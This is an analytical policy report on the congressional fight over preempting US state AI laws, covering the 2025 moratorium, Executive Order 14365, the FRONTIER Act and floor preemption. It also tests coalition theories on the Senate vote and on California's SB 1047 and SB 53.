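Major technology companies increasingly want Congress to pass AI standards that would replace state laws, according to policy analysts quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Unions, civil liberties groups, AI safety groups and many state legislators oppose this. Some people on both sides support safety plans and incident reports for frontier models. They disagree about whether states should keep the power to require these after Congress acts, and whether states should give it up before then.

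### How preemption works

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law when a company cannot obey both. Congress can also write a clause that displaces state laws on a whole subject, even those that don't conflict with federal law. The president has no such power (Roll Call, *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard*, 2026), though his administration can ask courts to strike down state laws as unconstitutional.

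A preemption clause can take three forms. Suppose one state gives developers 24 hours to report a serious incident and another gives them 15 days.

- **Federal minimum, or "floor".** Congress requires a report within 72 hours and lets states demand more. The 24-hour rule stays in force, while the 15-day rule no longer matters.
- **Uniform standard.** Congress requires a report within 72 hours and forbids states to set any other deadline.
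- **Moratorium.** Congress forbids states to set deadlines and sets none itself, so no company has to report.

One bill can combine these forms. If Congress sets duties for the largest developers but stops states from regulating any developer, the bill creates a uniform standard for those developers and a moratorium on state rules for all others.

### Arguments for a national standard

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told a Washington panel on December 1 that state laws may define AI products differently or impose conflicting requirements on companies. Some online safety rules, for example, require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He also warned that small businesses would bear the heaviest costs and that some services might leave certain states (Keith, 2026,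 *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. More than 90% of the estimated savings therefore depends on CCIA's assumption that state laws slow adoption. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which only 131 became law.

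Compliance costs are a weak argument against the state laws on frontier safety. Only California, New York and Illinois have them, their definitions are similar, and a company that reported every incident within 72 hours would meet the ordinary deadline in all three. The argument is stronger against laws that also cover small developers.

The interstate argument does apply to frontier models, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. A California rule about training therefore affects people in Texas, who have no vote in California. Amy Bos of the trade group NetChoice told Roll Call that "AI doesn't stop at state borders and AI policies shouldn't either". These effects on other states are a good reason for Congress to write the rules, but they do not justify blocking state rules while there are no federal ones.

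Supporters also appeal to national security. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause the country to fall behind China, as MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports. That overstates the variation, since there are only three state laws and they are similar. A better security argument is that federal officials can use classified information to test models, and that each state office holding sensitive incident reports gives spies another target. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act evidently think this risk is manageable, because their bill lets state attorneys general ask for copies of the reports.

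### Arguments for state authority

States have acted faster than Congress. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, while Congress has not yet passed a frontier safety law. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, calls state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability". Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, said at the December panel that states could test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on.

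This may have happened with deadlines for reporting incidents. The June draft in Congress used California's 15 days, but its sponsors switched in July to the 72 hours that New York and Illinois had chosen. Nobody can yet say which deadline works better, because the New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027. Experiments with frontier models are also hard to confine to one state. If a company changes its model to satisfy New York, people in every other state get the changed model too, which leaves researchers without a comparison group.

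States also make mistakes. In May 2026, Colorado's legislators replaced their 2024 AI Act, which covered "high-risk" uses of AI. Opponents of state regulation could cite this as evidence of hasty drafting, but supporters could answer that Colorado corrected its law within two years.

Supporters of preemption want Congress to move quickly. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, said in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", because state laws differ and keep accumulating. Opponents worry that Congress will stop the states from regulating AI and then lose interest in writing a federal standard.

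### The executive order of December 2025

After the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill, Senator Cruz and other supporters tried to put preemption into the annual defense policy bill and failed again. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank, told Roll Call that the leading objection to the moratorium was that "you can't preempt something with nothing".

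On December 11 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Since he could not preempt state laws himself, he told federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

- The Justice Department would form a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court, for example as unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce.
- The Commerce Department would identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States with such laws would lose access to some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband program.
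- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Federal Communications Commission would work on federal policies that might help to override state laws.
- Two White House officials would draft legislation for Congress. It was to leave alone state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and the state governments' own use of AI.

The Justice Department set up its task force in January, but by May the Commerce Department's review and both commissions' work had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. On July 1 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

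Opponents challenged the administration's authority from the start. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws. EPIC later told the FTC that the agency could not preempt state law either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

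The administration still had some influence. xAI sued over Colorado's act, and the Justice Department intervened against the state. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement that same day and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement on May 14, before any court had ruled on the merits of the lawsuits. EPIC objected that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

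In Utah, the White House opposed an AI bill without going to court. Fiefia had introduced HB 286, which would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it passed a House committee without dissent. On February 12 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The letter may not have caused the bill's failure, but state legislators from the president's own party had reason to take it seriously.

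### The White House framework of March 2026

On March 20 the White House published the legislative proposal that the order had called for, a four-page framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) quotes its central demand, that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". Under the proposal, states also could not penalize developers when someone else uses their products unlawfully, or unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be legal without it. They could still enforce general laws to protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, decide where companies build data centers, and set rules for AI in their own schools and police forces.

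A bipartisan Texas law illustrates how this would work. It requires government agencies and health care providers to disclose when they use AI with the public, and it prohibits developing AI that encourages people to harm themselves or commit crimes. Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor, told the Associated Press (*White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026) that a federal law following the framework could override parts of the Texas code and leave others in force. The prohibition looks more vulnerable than the disclosure requirement because it expressly covers development. Texas might be able to keep it by banning companies from offering such systems rather than from building them.

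House Republican leaders endorsed the framework immediately. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said it lacked strong accountability for AI companies. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican with her own AI bill, had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium. She called the framework a roadmap and welcomed the administration to the discussion, but did not promise to vote for preemption. Republican leaders also considered attaching preemption to a package of children's online safety bills that might attract Democrats, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

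### The three-year bar in the June draft

The discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4 separated building a model from using it, as the framework had. It would bar states for three years from having laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still apply general laws, such as those on privacy and civil rights, and regulate models at or after deployment. Unlike the framework, the draft combined this limit with detailed federal duties for frontier developers.

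Trahan defended the clause in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). She said that preemption without a meaningful federal standard "is a moratorium, and I won't sign onto that". She would accept preemption only in exchange for "the strongest possible federal standard". States would keep full authority over AI in hiring, housing, health care and credit, where it directly affects people, and lawsuits already under way against Meta and OpenAI could continue.

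The clause looks less clear-cut when applied to particular laws, such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers of any size to publish a summary of their training data. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would displace that law, so that transparency duties would fall on frontier companies and exempt startups and open-source developers. The exemption may be sensible, but the clause would work as a moratorium for the exempt developers, because no federal duty would replace the California one.

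California's SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. Trahan's office said the draft would displace part of this law too, and would have NIST write voluntary standards instead. Yet a system generates this content when someone uses it, and Trahan said states would keep full authority over use. Because the company has to build the watermarking tool beforehand, a court could treat the requirement as a rule about either how systems are built or how they are used.

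The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois clearly regulate development. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" them, but Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal version. It was stronger than the state laws on stolen model weights and daily fines, but weaker on models that deceive their developers. It was also weaker than the New York and Illinois laws on reporting deadlines. It therefore did not meet Trahan's condition that the federal standard be the strongest possible.

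The three-year limit was meant to reassure opponents. If the bill passed in 2026, preemption would end in December 2029, which Trahan said would force Congress to review the law. She contrasted it with Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what users post, which has no expiry date. Broadband Breakfast reported that the transparency and audit duties would expire at the same time. That would give both companies and safety advocates a reason to negotiate again, but if those negotiations failed, the country would have no federal frontier rules. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Congress could respond to new dangers during that time, but if it didn't, states could not regulate AI development themselves.

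### Supporters and opponents of the draft

Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Its opponents gave several different reasons for rejecting preemption:

- The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, refused to "tie the hands of states" that were trying to keep workers safe.
- The ACLU, a civil liberties organization, warned that states could lose protections ranging from privacy rules to antidiscrimination requirements.
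- The Alliance for Secure AI praised the focus on catastrophic risk but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".
- Carson said the draft would turn the current minimum standards in state law into a federal ceiling. His organization ran advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts.
- The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026), a statement by House Democrats, said that many of the groups they had consulted did not consider the draft a basis for productive dialogue.

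The ACLU's warning is overstated when applied to general privacy and civil rights laws, which the draft expressly preserved. It is more plausible when applied to a state law that requires developers to test a model for bias before release, because such a law specifically regulates development.

A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter on June 16 predicting that technology companies would use the clause to ask courts to strike down state measures. The watermarking and Texas examples make this prediction credible. Companies could benefit even from cases they lost, because a state might stop enforcing a law while the courts decided, as Colorado did.

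### The clause in the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors split their draft into several bills so that different House committees could consider them, and put the frontier safety rules in the FRONTIER Act. That bill replaces the ban on states regulating AI development with a narrower one. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas connected with catastrophic risk: disclosing how they manage risks, undergoing outside audits, and reporting incidents. The bill expressly preserves general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors, and states' rules for their own AI systems.

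| State provision | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2013: training data summaries | Displaced | Probably survives, because it isn't about catastrophic risk |
| SB 942: watermarks | Partly displaced | Probably survives, for the same reason |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315: safety plans and incident reports | Displaced, with federal duties in their place | Displaced, if courts accept the sponsors' reading of "new" |
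| SB 53: whistleblower protection | Displaced, with federal protection in its place | Probably survives, because it is outside the three areas |

The bill does not define the word "new." It could mean obligations that a state adds after the bill becomes law, in which case all three existing frontier laws would stay in force. It could also mean any obligation beyond those in federal law. Rep. Trahan's office wrote in July that the sponsors were targeting SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but a judge might give more weight to the text Congress passed than to a summary from one member's office. The sponsors could avoid years of litigation by naming the laws they want to displace.

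The July clause covers fewer subjects than the June one, but it could last much longer because the section on state laws has no expiry date. Only six weeks earlier, Trahan had presented the three-year limit as an important safeguard.

The ban on state rules would also begin too soon. It would apply as soon as the bill became law, whereas large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal safety plan and hire an auditor. If the ban covers existing laws, California could not enforce its own requirement for safety plans in the meantime. Most companies would probably leave their current plans online, but a company that broke its plan might escape any penalty. Congress could fix this by keeping state duties in force until the matching federal duties begin.

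Another gap would be permanent. If the developer in the earlier example, with $600 million in annual revenue, had spent only $900 million on AI development, the FRONTIER Act would not require a safety plan from it but would stop California from requiring one under SB 53. For this company, the uniform standard would have the same effect as a moratorium on state safety plan requirements.

### Trahan's rewrite and the prospects for a law

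According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September that the FRONTIER Act would get a committee hearing in November. He said it could then join other parts of the original package in a single bill, which the House might vote on in December. Instead, after Democrats won the House in November, Trahan began to rewrite the clause. On November 19 she released an outline that calls for "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep those that protect people more. By December 1 Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues.

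A federal floor would address Carson's complaint about a ceiling and let California keep its safety plan requirement for the $600 million company. But someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one, which can be difficult. New York can fine a repeat offender up to $3 million per violation, while the FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million a day. New York's maximum would therefore be higher than the federal one for a report that is two days late, but lower for one that is four days late.

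A state law can also be stronger than the federal one in some parts and weaker in others. SB 53 covers some companies that the FRONTIER Act would exempt from safety plans, but it gives developers more time to report most incidents. If judges compared whole statutes, they might have to keep or discard all of SB 53, so comparing individual provisions would make more sense. Trahan had not released the full text by late November, so it was not known how she would handle this problem. Congress could let a federal official make these comparisons, which would give companies answers faster than lawsuits would, but states might not trust an official from an administration that has spent a year attacking their laws.

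A floor gives up much of what industry wanted from preemption, because any state could still add stricter rules. At the December panel, Schruers said the goal was "a harmonized national approach", not preemption itself. Butler thought Congress could provide one by matching the strongest state protections, which would leave states less reason to add their own. Companies would then get consistency by accepting the strictest rules, which the trade groups that want a single standard have not offered to do.

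Fiefia suggested that the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and that states handle child safety, deepfakes and fraud. The July bill, as written, is close to this. But Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers, apparently because he does not expect Congress to address catastrophic risks soon. He was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and Butler did not expect the president to sign one in that time. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive.

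## How do coalitions across party lines form?

Members of both parties would have to agree on a text to pass the comprehensive AI law that Fiefia doubted Congress could produce within 12 months. An alliance that agrees on a text and passes it is an enacting coalition. A blocking coalition only has to defeat someone else's text, so its members can disagree about what should replace it. In 2025, a blocking coalition in the U.S. Senate defeated a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and an enacting coalition in California passed a frontier safety law a year after the governor had vetoed a stricter one. These cases allow a rough test of two well-known scholarly explanations of why unlikely allies work together.

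### Two theories of unlikely alliances

In 1988 the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith published the advocacy coalition framework, a theory about long disputes in which people have conflicting goals and also disagree about technical facts. Sabatier (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, later restated it with Christopher Weible. They divide political beliefs into three levels:

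- Deep core beliefs are general views about human nature, liberty, equality, and the roles of government and markets. People acquire them mostly in childhood and rarely change them.
- Policy core beliefs apply to a whole field of policy. In AI they would include how serious the risks are and whether governments or companies should control them. These are also very hard to change.
- Secondary beliefs concern details, such as a deadline or a budget. People revise them more easily when they see new evidence.

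People look for allies who share their policy core beliefs, and they form an advocacy coalition if they also coordinate their actions. Coordination can mean carrying out a joint plan, or just watching what an ally does and acting to complement it. Most fields have between two and five coalitions. Conflict hardens them, because people remember defeats better than victories and start to see their opponents as more powerful and malicious than they probably are, which Sabatier and Weible call the "devil shift".

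Opposing coalitions can agree on details. Around Lake Tahoe, for example, people who want to develop land and people who want to preserve it might both accept limits on building on steep slopes, where erosion is severe. Sunstein calls this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized."

The economist Bruce Yandle offered a less flattering explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He recalls joining a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, ready to teach officials some economics. To his surprise, industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and some feared he would get rid of them. He concluded that a rule can protect a business from competition while people believe it serves only the public interest.

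Yandle's example is the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close. Officials were content because the laws were easy to administer. The Baptists and bootleggers did not need to share a belief or even speak to each other. Yandle later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

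Neither theory was written with AI in mind, but each implies something about who should cooperate on it.

| Question | Advocacy coalition framework | Bootleggers and Baptists |
|---|---|---|
| Who should work together on AI? | Republicans and Democrats who agree on how dangerous AI is and who should control it | Safety advocates and a business that gains from the same rule, such as a large developer whose rivals can't afford to comply |
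| What should bring about a new law? | A shock, such as an accident or a change of government; slow learning; or a stalemate that every side finds unacceptable | A public concern that a business can turn to its advantage |
| What would count against the theory? | Lasting cooperation between people with opposed policy core beliefs | A rule that succeeds although the businesses with most at stake oppose it |

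Researchers applying the advocacy coalition framework to American AI policy under President Biden identified one coalition that wanted minimal regulation for the sake of innovation and another that wanted stricter controls on ethical grounds. They concluded that the first had kept regulation limited. Sorting people and groups only by how strictly they want to regulate AI is too coarse for the politics that followed, because it would put a civil rights group and a religious conservative on the same side without explaining how they came to agree.

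Coalitions across party lines may form partly because the subject is new. Political scientists who studied legislators' early choices on AI found broad support from both parties, even for more controversial kinds of regulation. They attributed this to the issue having no established party positions, settled coalitions or obvious institutional home. Lake (2026) also points out in *What Survives Legalisation?*, a thesis on the EU's AI Act, that the framework suits long disputes better than short ones, but the fight over the moratorium ended within a few months.

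### The moratorium reaches the Senate

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which gets some of its funding from Google and Amazon, proposed a "learning period moratorium" on state AI laws in a May 2024 post. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the idea to that post. Representative Obernolte said at a conference in February 2025 that Congress couldn't preempt state laws without replacing them. He then became one of the main House supporters of a moratorium that preempted state laws without replacing them.

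Republicans put the moratorium into President Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, which passed the House by a single vote in May 2025. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia, said afterward that she hadn't known the clause was there and would have voted no. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill.

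A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but only if its provisions concern the budget. Senator Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband money, which states could receive only if they stopped regulating AI. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on whether provisions qualify, accepted this, which surprised lobbyists on both sides. She then reopened her decision, and the sponsors clarified that a state would risk its share of the existing $42.5 billion broadband program only if it took some of the new money.

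The condition on the broadband money put more pressure on the sponsors' own party than on the opposing party. Montana and New York expected similar amounts from the program, but the money equaled 22% of Montana's budget and 0.3% of New York's, according to Obsolete. Rural states with Republican governments had more to lose by refusing the new money and more reason to resent having to choose.

### Who objected, and why

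The opponents had little in common beyond wanting to remove the clause.

| Opponents | What they did | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other Republican governors | Wrote to congressional leaders | States would lose the power to protect their citizens |
| 40 state attorneys general from both parties | Warned Congress | The clause would nullify laws on deepfakes, AI-generated sexual images, rent-setting algorithms and phone scams |
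| Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas | Published an open letter | Texas had just passed a law to protect children and could not respond for two years |
| Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media | Lobbied senators | States needed to protect children from chatbots and sexual deepfakes |
| Unions | Joined the opposition | States should stay free to protect workers, as the AFL-CIO also argued against the June 2026 draft |
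| Senator Hawley | Urged colleagues to kill the clause | Large technology companies should not get special treatment |
| Representative Greene | Threatened to vote against the entire budget bill | The clause violated states' rights and could help create dangerous AI |
| Steve Bannon, a populist broadcaster and former Trump adviser | Pressed Senator Blackburn's office | Technology companies should not go ten years without regulation |
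| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Wrote a newspaper article | States could not act, and no national policy would take their place |

Some of these reasons would lead to opposite policies. Paxton wanted Texas to keep its regulation light, while many of the progressive groups wanted stricter laws. A governor who opposes all federal interference would resist both the moratorium and a strong national AI standard, but a union might welcome such a standard. These differences did not matter in June 2025, because the moratorium's opponents only had to agree to delete one clause.

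Sabatier and Weible describe a similar alliance in California, where recreational and commercial fishers united against protected areas off the coast. The two groups disagreed about what had caused the decline in fish, so each coordinated mostly with its own members. The moratorium's opponents also worked largely in separate groups, and a few people connected them.

Demand Progress, a technology policy group, organized more than 140 civil society organizations. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AI Policy Network, two advocacy groups that work with both parties, followed the votes in the Senate. The Future of Life Institute's chief lobbyist, Jason Van Beek, understood the Republican leadership, having worked on Majority Leader John Thune's 2004 campaign and then spent two decades as a Senate aide. Senator Blackburn reportedly delivered a letter to Thune, also signed by Hawley and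 Kentucky's Rand Paul, asking him to remove the clause. Thune nevertheless kept it in the bill until the end.

### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise and the vote

Removing the clause took a majority, so even with all 47 senators in the Democratic caucus, its opponents needed four Republicans. Hawley, Paul and Wisconsin's Ron Johnson had rebelled, bringing the total to 50. An amendment fails on a tie unless the vice president breaks it, so Blackburn's vote could have been decisive. Two other Republicans, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott, had raised concerns but might have accepted a milder version.

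Cruz and Blackburn negotiated a compromise that shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. The last exemption mattered in Blackburn's state, Tennessee, which has a large music industry. But the exemptions applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so companies could still have challenged those laws in court.

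Bannon and other populists complained to Blackburn's office. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives more weight to a letter in which 130 organizations explained the problem with the exemptions. Both could have influenced her, since the letter gave her a legal reason to withdraw and the complaints gave her a political one. She said the text did not do enough for "kids, creators and conservatives" and that Congress should first pass laws on children's safety and privacy, but she remained open to preemption later.

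Early on July 1, Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, offered an amendment to delete the moratorium. It passed 99 to 1, with Cruz voting to delete his own provision. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium.

The margin greatly overstates how many senators opposed the idea. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told Woolf that by about one in the morning everyone realized the clause didn't have enough votes to survive. After that, a senator who voted to keep it would have gained nothing and given future opponents an easy attack ad about child safety. A better estimate of the opposition is 53 senators, counting the Democrats and the six Republicans who had objected or expressed concerns, although others may have objected privately. Cruz and his allies were trying to pass preemption again within months.

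The large margin still mattered in practice, because opponents had feared that Thune would restore the clause in a final package of amendments, which senators usually support along party lines. Restoring it would have been hard to defend after 99 senators had voted to remove it. It would also have been risky in the House, where Greene had promised to vote no and the first version had passed by one vote.

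### What the vote implies for the theories

Yandle's theory does not explain the winning side well, because most of the commercial money was on the other side. American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta has funded with tens of millions of dollars, told reporters it was spending a seven-figure sum on advertisements for the moratorium. A lobbyist for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft also promoted the moratorium. Musicians who wanted control over copies of their voices had a commercial reason to oppose it, and Anthropic may have hoped that state rules would restrain its competitors, but neither led the campaign against it.

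The theory fits the losing side better. Companies wanted relief from state laws, and competition with China gave them a public-spirited argument for it. One American Edge advertisement quoted a manufacturer saying that China must not "get the upper hand". According to *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of Yandle's work, the administration in power heavily influences which moral arguments succeed. A Republican White House was receptive to the argument about China, but the companies lost because enough Republican senators cared more about children or states' rights.

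The industry also made a tactical mistake. A consultant to opponents of the moratorium told Obsolete that companies had made it harder for national Democrats to side with them by using a Republican budget bill, with Cruz as the public face. A year earlier, prominent Democrats had helped the same companies defeat a bill in California. The trade group TechNet had asked for a milder pause on state laws about frontier models until national standards were ready. This might have kept some of the governors and child-safety groups out of the fight.

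### Populist and pro-technology Republicans

Woolf describes the dispute over the moratorium as a clash between two parts of Trump's movement. Investors such as Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, and allies in Congress such as Cruz, expect technology to make the country richer and don't want government to interfere. Populists such as Bannon, Greene and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson distrust large companies, especially those in Silicon Valley. The two groups had already fought over visas for skilled foreign workers, whom technology companies hire in large numbers.

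Some conservatives also have religious objections. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, attributes much of the concern on the right to the belief that God gave people a special place that nothing else should take. Joe Allen, a contributor to Bannon's podcast, considers it blasphemous to try to build something greater than the human mind. A group of Christian ministers took a milder position in a May 2025 letter to the White House, saying they wanted the AI revolution to continue, but responsibly.

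Not everyone fits into one of the two camps. Woolf places Elon Musk among the technologists, but Musk had warned about AI for over a decade and supported California's safety bill in 2024. Paxton is friendly to business but objected because of one kind of harm. Coalition builders therefore have to know which part of a bill each person cares about and can't rely on a list of populists.

The division continued after the vote. A week after the White House published its framework for a national AI law in March 2026, Republicans in Congress disagreed publicly about AI's effects on voters and children, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026). Mitchell's *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations* (2026), published in the conservative Daily Signal, described two movements competing to shape the resulting bill, one that puts children first and one that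 wants to accelerate AI.

Sabatier's framework explains some of the alliances that outlived the moratorium. Hawley and Blumenthal both distrust AI companies and think the government should test models, so they appear to share policy core beliefs on AI, though they disagree on much else. They were still promoting their joint bill in September 2026. The governors and the progressive groups shared only a position on one clause, so the framework gives no reason to expect them to keep working together.

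### SB 1047: a broad coalition that failed

California's AI safety debate began in February 2024, when Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. Democrats had large enough majorities in both chambers to pass bills without Republican votes. California therefore tells us more about how groups with different interests agree on legislation than about how the parties do.

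The state senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, according to Fortune (2024). The bill then became much more controversial. Its supporters included Musk, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank. The companies argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the development of models. Fortune noted that some opponents had previously asked for regulation. Microsoft did not formally oppose the bill but said it would prefer a national law.

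The opposition also crossed ideological lines. In late August, eight organizations asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) lists that center-left technology group alongside TechFreedom and the R Street Institute, which favor free markets. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* objects both that some of the bill's requirements were stricter than Europe's and that legislators had reduced CalCompute, a planned public computing service for researchers, to a feasibility study. A free-market think tank would not normally object to cutting a public computing service, but the complaint gave other signatories a reason to join.

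Wiener made concessions. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, count ten major revisions, including one that replaced a planned new state agency with a nine-member board. Anthropic, whose suggestions had influenced some of the changes, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. The bill's large opponents still opposed it.

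Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and said it could give the public a false sense of security. The veto shows that a bill can attract scientists, actors and a billionaire for different reasons and still fail if its opponents are better connected to the governor.

### The expert report and SB 53

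When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three academic leaders for advice on regulating AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. They published a draft report in March 2025, collected comments, and released the final version in June.

The people who worked on the report had very different views of AI. The draft's reviewers included Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for doubting the more extreme claims about AI. The writing group included Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who studies harms that AI already causes. Besides incident reporting, Bommasani and colleagues recommended greater transparency, whistleblower protections and third-party assessments, an approach they summed up as "trust but verify".

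A legislator could now support these measures without defending SB 1047. Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, early in 2025, mainly to protect whistleblowers and revive CalCompute. In July, after the report came out and the Senate deleted the moratorium, he added requirements for safety plans and incident reports. The table compares the final versions of his two bills.

| Demand | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
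|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut a model down fully | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
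| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

Penalties fell especially steeply. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, so its maximum penalty for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, compared with $1 million in SB 53. Wiener also dropped an audit requirement that he had added to SB 53 in July, even though the experts had recommended third-party assessment.

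Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in early September. The legislature passed it later that month, and Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI and Meta, which had both opposed SB 1047, commented favorably on SB 53 once it was law, though some trade groups still objected. Newsom's change of position mattered more than any company's, because the legislature had also passed the earlier bill.

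Yandle's theory explains part of this. Large developers already published safety policies, so the law required little new work from them, and it kept competitors from saving money by dropping theirs. Anthropic said it wanted mandatory disclosure for this reason. But the law, like the FRONTIER Act, would do little to keep small competitors out. A better explanation for OpenAI's and Meta's milder reaction may be that they preferred this law to a stricter one.

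That possibility also fits Sabatier and Weible's account of how opposing coalitions reach agreement. They list nine conditions, including a status quo that all sides find unacceptable, leaders whom both sides respect, a substantial dispute over facts, and no attractive alternatives elsewhere. California met these fairly well. Safety advocates had no law after the veto, while companies faced new bills in other states and had just failed to get relief from Congress. The process did not meet another condition, that every major group can veto the result. The experts wrote the report themselves, and Wiener still had to bargain over the bill.

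### The Statement on Superintelligence

An even wider alliance formed in October 2025 around the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The more than 800 people who had signed it at its release included Hinton and Bengio; Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Prince Harry.

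These people could agree partly because the institute asked for little. A signatory did not have to define superintelligence, choose an agency to enforce the ban or decide what would count as scientific consensus. Signing also required no ongoing work, so the alliance hardly meets Sabatier and Weible's test of coordination. Bannon could sign because he fears machines will replace people made in God's image, and Hinton because he fears nobody will be able to control the machines.

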